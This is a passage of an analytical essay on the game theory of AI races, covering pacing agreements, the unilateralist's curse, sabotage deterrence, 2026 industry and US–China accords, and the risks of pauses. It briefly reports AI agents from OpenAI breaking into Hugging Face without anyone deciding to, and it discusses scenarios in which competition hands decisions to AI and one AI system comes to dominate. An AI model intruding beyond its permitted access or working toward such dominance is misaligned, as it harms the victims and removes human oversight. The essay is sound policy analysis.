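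| λ above (1 − g)α | Pacing, while constant racing is no longer stable |

In one of their examples, the two cut-offs are 0.5 and 1, and the hazard rate is 0.9. Two firms that start level would each earn 16% more if both paced than if both raced. Racing is still stable, because a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing loses about 1.5% of its expected profits.

Below the lower cut-off, both firms earn more if both race than if both pace, so they have no conflict for an agreement to resolve. Their interests do conflict with everyone else's, because the firms in the model count only their own lost profits and ignore the deaths. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also counted the harm to society. Faster safety progress and greater patience would also help.

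Secrecy makes pacing harder. If nobody outside a firm can see a model until its release, the firm can race during the delay without its rival reacting. When safety advances at half the firms' top speed, a year of secrecy gives the racing firm a lead equal to six months of full-speed work. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators, outside inspectors who work within a company and track its progress, could shorten the delay.

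Armstrong and colleagues thought information usually makes a race more dangerous, while Fudenberg and Koh think it makes restraint easier. They differ because their models let firms do different things with the information. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team chooses only once, so it can only react to a close rival by taking more risk. In Fudenberg and Koh's, a firm can keep changing its speed, so it can offer to slow down for as long as its rival does and check that the rival is doing so.

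### Races between states

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, apply similar reasoning to two states. Each state chooses between a moratorium and racing, which has an assumed 15% risk of catastrophe. The outcome depends mainly on how bad each state thinks losing control of superintelligence would be, compared with the benefit of winning safely.

If both states consider loss of control bad enough, each pauses whatever the other does. If neither does, both race. In between, they may face a game of trust like the one with risks of 35% and 50%, or the leading state may pause while the other keeps racing in the hope of overtaking it. A moratorium is easier to sustain if the winner's advantage is smaller or if nobody is sure who would win. Racing looks more attractive if both states are confident of winning, which can produce spurious unanimity.

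Roussel and colleagues argue that governments may soon have selfish reasons to agree to a moratorium, because people increasingly see loss of control as a serious danger. Much of their evidence comes from open letters and opinion polls, which record the views of researchers and the public, but the model depends on the views of whoever decides for the United States and China. Two of the paper's seven authors are also affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. This is a reason to look carefully at the claim that opinion is shifting toward their position, though it doesn't affect the mathematics.

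Most of these models have only two players. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) acknowledges that the real race may include private companies and smaller states, and that countries could choose how much to spend on safety research instead of all learning at a fixed rate. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) likewise models the United States and China as the two main actors. The disputes over chip exports showed that the president and Congress may value the same outcome differently, so it isn't obvious whose payoffs should represent the United States.

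### The unilateralist's curse

Rivalry isn't necessary for separate decisions to go wrong. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, describe a problem that arises even when everyone wants what is best for everybody. Suppose five well-meaning developers could each launch superintelligence, and a launch would in fact do more harm than good. Each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one of them launches is

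1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

With 20 developers it would be 88%. None of them is unusually careless, but the most optimistic one decides for all.

The paper gives the example of Thomas Austin, a landowner who brought a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done the same but hadn't. Austin reportedly thought a few rabbits could do little harm. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

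The same arithmetic applies when any one developer can block a good project. If a beneficial launch needs all five developers to agree, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting it, the chance that at least one blocks it is also 41%. Bostrom and colleagues mention vetoes in the United Nations Security Council, some of which may reflect honest disagreement about what is good for the world. The table compares four ways of deciding.

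| Who can approve a launch | Chance of approving a harmful launch | Chance of rejecting a beneficial one |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the five | 41% | 0.001% |
| One chosen developer | 10% | 10% |
| A majority of the five | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| All five together | 0.001% | 41% |

The table's figures hold only if the developers make mistakes independently. If all five relied on the same faulty safety test, they would all be wrong together, and every rule would have a 10% chance of error. AI companies use similar training methods and read the same research, so the real figures probably lie between those in the table and 10%.

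Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. The developers could share their evidence before deciding, although some information may be too dangerous or too valuable to share. A developer that can't consult the others could consider what it would mean to be the only one that wants to launch. The four others would probably have seen reasons not to, so it should demand much stronger evidence than it would if it were the only developer. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* emphasises that the curse therefore isn't a flaw in all agents, as people often misunderstand it to be.

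Developers could also defer to the group while still disagreeing with it. They might follow existing laws, hold a vote, or imagine how a vote would go. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to suspend research that combined DNA from different organisms. They resumed it after a 1975 conference at Asilomar, California, produced safety guidelines.

A vote among AI companies would have its own bias, because people who think superintelligence is too dangerous to build are less likely to have founded a company that could build it. Bostrom and colleagues consider this problem and the case for giving a vote to everyone the decision affects. A wider vote would correct some of the bias, but deciding by a majority of humanity would face the practical obstacles described earlier.

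Deferring to the group can also prevent useful actions. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. Bostrom and colleagues admit that historical examples may not support their principle, and the essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* cites this admission in arguing against them. Bostrom and colleagues respond that people may remember lone dissenters' successes better than their failures, and that past societies may have been so conformist that a bias towards acting alone did some good. Whichever explanation is right, most of the successes come from cases where others could have repaired a mistake.

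### Threatening to sabotage a rival

States that can't trust each other to hold back might be able to deter each other from pushing ahead. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposes a form of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that tried to dominate the world through superintelligence would expect its rivals to sabotage the project, at first with spies and cyberattacks and eventually by bombing its data centres. Fudenberg and Koh count this among the proposals for sustaining cooperation between the United States and China.

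The two-developer game shows how such a threat might work. Suppose the developers are now states, and either can sabotage the other. The target falls behind, and the saboteur launches first with a 2% risk. This outcome is worth 98 to the saboteur. But the attack may start a war, which is worth 0 to both states.

A state whose rival is racing can get 57.4 by racing too. It prefers sabotage if the chance of war is below 41%, so above that level its threat of sabotage isn't credible. If the rival is holding back, sabotage still offers 98 to a state that would otherwise get 68.6, so an unprovoked attack is tempting if the chance of war is below 30%. The chance of war must therefore be between 30% and 41% for the threat to deter racing without also tempting either state to attack unprovoked.

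A defender of the strategy could answer that an unprovoked attack is less tempting because the victim would strike back at the attacker's data centres. That widens the range, but each state still has to believe that its rival has made the same calculation.

Critics of the proposal, including the forecaster Peter Wildeford and researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, questioned whether deterrence would be as stable as it was with nuclear weapons. A missile launch is unmistakable, but progress towards superintelligence is gradual and mostly hidden, so states may disagree about when a project has advanced far enough to justify sabotage, or notice too late. Sabotage might also delay a project only briefly, because a developer can copy its software and spread its computers over many sites.

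The strategy depends heavily on treating each state as one agent. A government must know what its companies are doing before it can promise that they will hold back. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, nobody at OpenAI had decided to attack it. If similar agents had broken into a Chinese laboratory, Beijing would have had to work out, perhaps within hours, whether the break-in was an accident, a company's decision or an act of the American government.

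Nuclear deterrence had the same weakness, as the shooting down of the spy plane over Cuba showed, but it has held so far. However, it mostly involved weapons that governments owned, whereas the most advanced AI is being developed by private companies, which have their own reasons to keep going.

### What companies and governments agreed in 2026

Anthropic used to promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company dropped this promise in February 2026 and would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor.

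For a single company, the change makes sense. In the two-developer game, a developer that always holds back gets 36 if its rival races. But if every company will pause only when it is well ahead, and the leader is never more than a few months ahead, no company pauses. Each company's policy is reasonable given the others', but together the policies prevent the outcome that each company would prefer.

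In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. According to Fudenberg and Koh, it urged the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing frontier AI. The employees couldn't commit their employers to anything by signing, so they were asking for a way to change the strategic situation the companies face. But OpenAI's staff forced Sam Altman's return in 2023, so no AI company can assume that its employees' wishes don't matter.

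Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, took up the same theme in September in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wanted AI companies to slow down so that safety research and institutions could catch up. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) lists the three steps he proposed: embedded evaluators, coordination across the industry, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for other companies, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Musk and Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, also supported slowing down.

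Evaluators are the most useful part of this for anyone worried about a race, because they make rivals more likely to find out in time that a company is racing, though they don't reduce what it could gain by doing so. In the two-developer game, the chance of rivals finding out in time had to be above 66%. An evaluator would do little to raise that chance if it couldn't report to other companies or saw only what the company chose to show.

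Altman's and Musk's support for a slower pace is a weaker commitment than the pledge on evaluators, because a company can support slowing down in general and still oppose every specific delay. OpenAI had paused some of its training that summer because of its own models' behaviour, not as part of an agreement. An agreement between competitors to slow down could also break competition law unless a government approved it. Fudenberg and Koh cite critics, including the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz, who warn that government intervention could mainly protect the leading companies and their profits.

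On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on superintelligence at the White House. Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) describes a voluntary agreement that covers internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight but cannot be enforced in court. Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the two countries had agreed days earlier to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold talks about superintelligence. The next exchange was due by November.

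A channel for discussing incidents could prevent some of the misunderstandings that make sabotage dangerous. If AI agents from an American company broke into a Chinese laboratory, the American government could at least explain quickly that it hadn't ordered the attack.

The companies and the two governments are still separate agents. Evaluators and an incident channel could give them a more similar picture of the facts, but the companies and governments haven't agreed on how much risk is too much, and no shared body can order any of them to stop.

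Firms may not need a single decision-maker to hold back from racing. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, they act separately and in their own interest, and they hold back because each can see what the other is doing and respond. Restraint would then depend on how dangerous the companies think racing is for themselves, and on whether they can observe one another well enough.

### When a pause does harm

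Aiming for a particular launch date might be a mistake even if the date itself is good. Bostrom's planner could choose any date, but real governments and companies can only adopt policies that might change the date, and those policies have other effects. Bostrom calls this a problem of the second best, a term from economics for cases where the ideal is out of reach and moving closer to it in one respect can make things worse overall.

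Suppose the two developers agree to hold back, but an outsider catches up and launches with a 25% risk. Each developer then gets 0.75 × 40 = 30, compared with 57.4 from racing. If the chance of this happening is above 29%, they would do better without the agreement.

Bostrom lists many other ways in which a pause could backfire:

- It could come too early, achieve nothing, and leave people less willing to pause when it matters.
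- It could exempt military projects, which would move the work to places with less public oversight.
- Computers and algorithms could keep improving during the pause, so that progress afterwards would be sudden and harder to control.
- Countries could cheat, or accuse each other of cheating, and come into conflict.
- A short pause could become a permanent ban.

The risks vary with the kind of pause. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for a leading company to use its lead for extra safety work, because this requires no new authority and ends when a competitor catches up. A government moratorium can last longer but may be harder to end. An international ban with effective inspections could avoid some of the problems of military exemptions, but if the ban turned out to be a mistake, AI development could not continue anywhere else.

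The list gives no probabilities, so we can't use it to judge whether a given pause would do more harm than good. Bostrom also mentions possible benefits of campaigning for a pause, such as more money for safety research. The second-best problem applies equally to going ahead, because Bostrom's own plan of fast development and a brief late pause also depends on companies and governments doing the right thing at the right time. By then, they might be competing too intensely to stop.

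He suggests a more limited agreement for when American and Chinese projects are equally advanced and about to build dangerous systems. Both countries would suspend large training runs for a fixed period, and inspectors would check that their biggest AI data centres were idle.

### If humanity really had one decision-maker

A world authority that controlled every AI project would end racing. Nobody would have to trust a rival or worry about the most optimistic of five developers. It would also bring the world closer to the single agent that many arguments about AI risk assume.

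Such an authority would have to monitor the world's data centres and overrule any country that objected. Bostrom warns that the machinery for enforcing a global ban could eventually lead to totalitarianism. A government that acted alone might create a related danger. If it exempted its military from a national moratorium, a few officials would have exclusive use of the most powerful AI and could use it to seize or keep power.

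A single decision-maker is also not especially likely to be right. In the example with five developers, letting one of them decide for everybody reduced the chance of a harmful launch from 41% to 10%, while a majority vote reduced it to 0.9%. The vote did better because it drew on several independent judgements, which a single ruler would lack. A ruler could appoint advisers, but they may not point out mistakes if their jobs depend on the ruler.

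The ruler would also have their own values. In the earlier examples, risk thresholds ranged from below 1% to more than 90%, depending on whose interests the planner counted and how it valued them. Someone who disagrees with one country's choice can now try to persuade another country, but if a world authority chose the wrong threshold, there would be no other government to appeal to.

But refusing to create such an authority doesn't guarantee that power will stay divided. If superintelligence gives its first owner a decisive advantage, the winner of a race could become the single decision-maker without anyone's agreement. Growiec and Prettner also describe how competition could force companies to hand more and more decisions to AI, because those that keep slower humans in charge lose to those that don't. Since anyone with enough computers can run many copies of the same software, one AI system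 might eventually dominate the rest, even if several companies had built theirs at the same time. Growiec and Prettner don't expect people to do well even if several AI systems remain in balance.

Limited agreements carry less of this danger than a world government. Inspectors can check whether a data centre is idle without having the power to tax people, police them or decide what they may say. They would still need access to sites that governments and companies prefer to keep secret, and someone would have to decide when the suspension ends.
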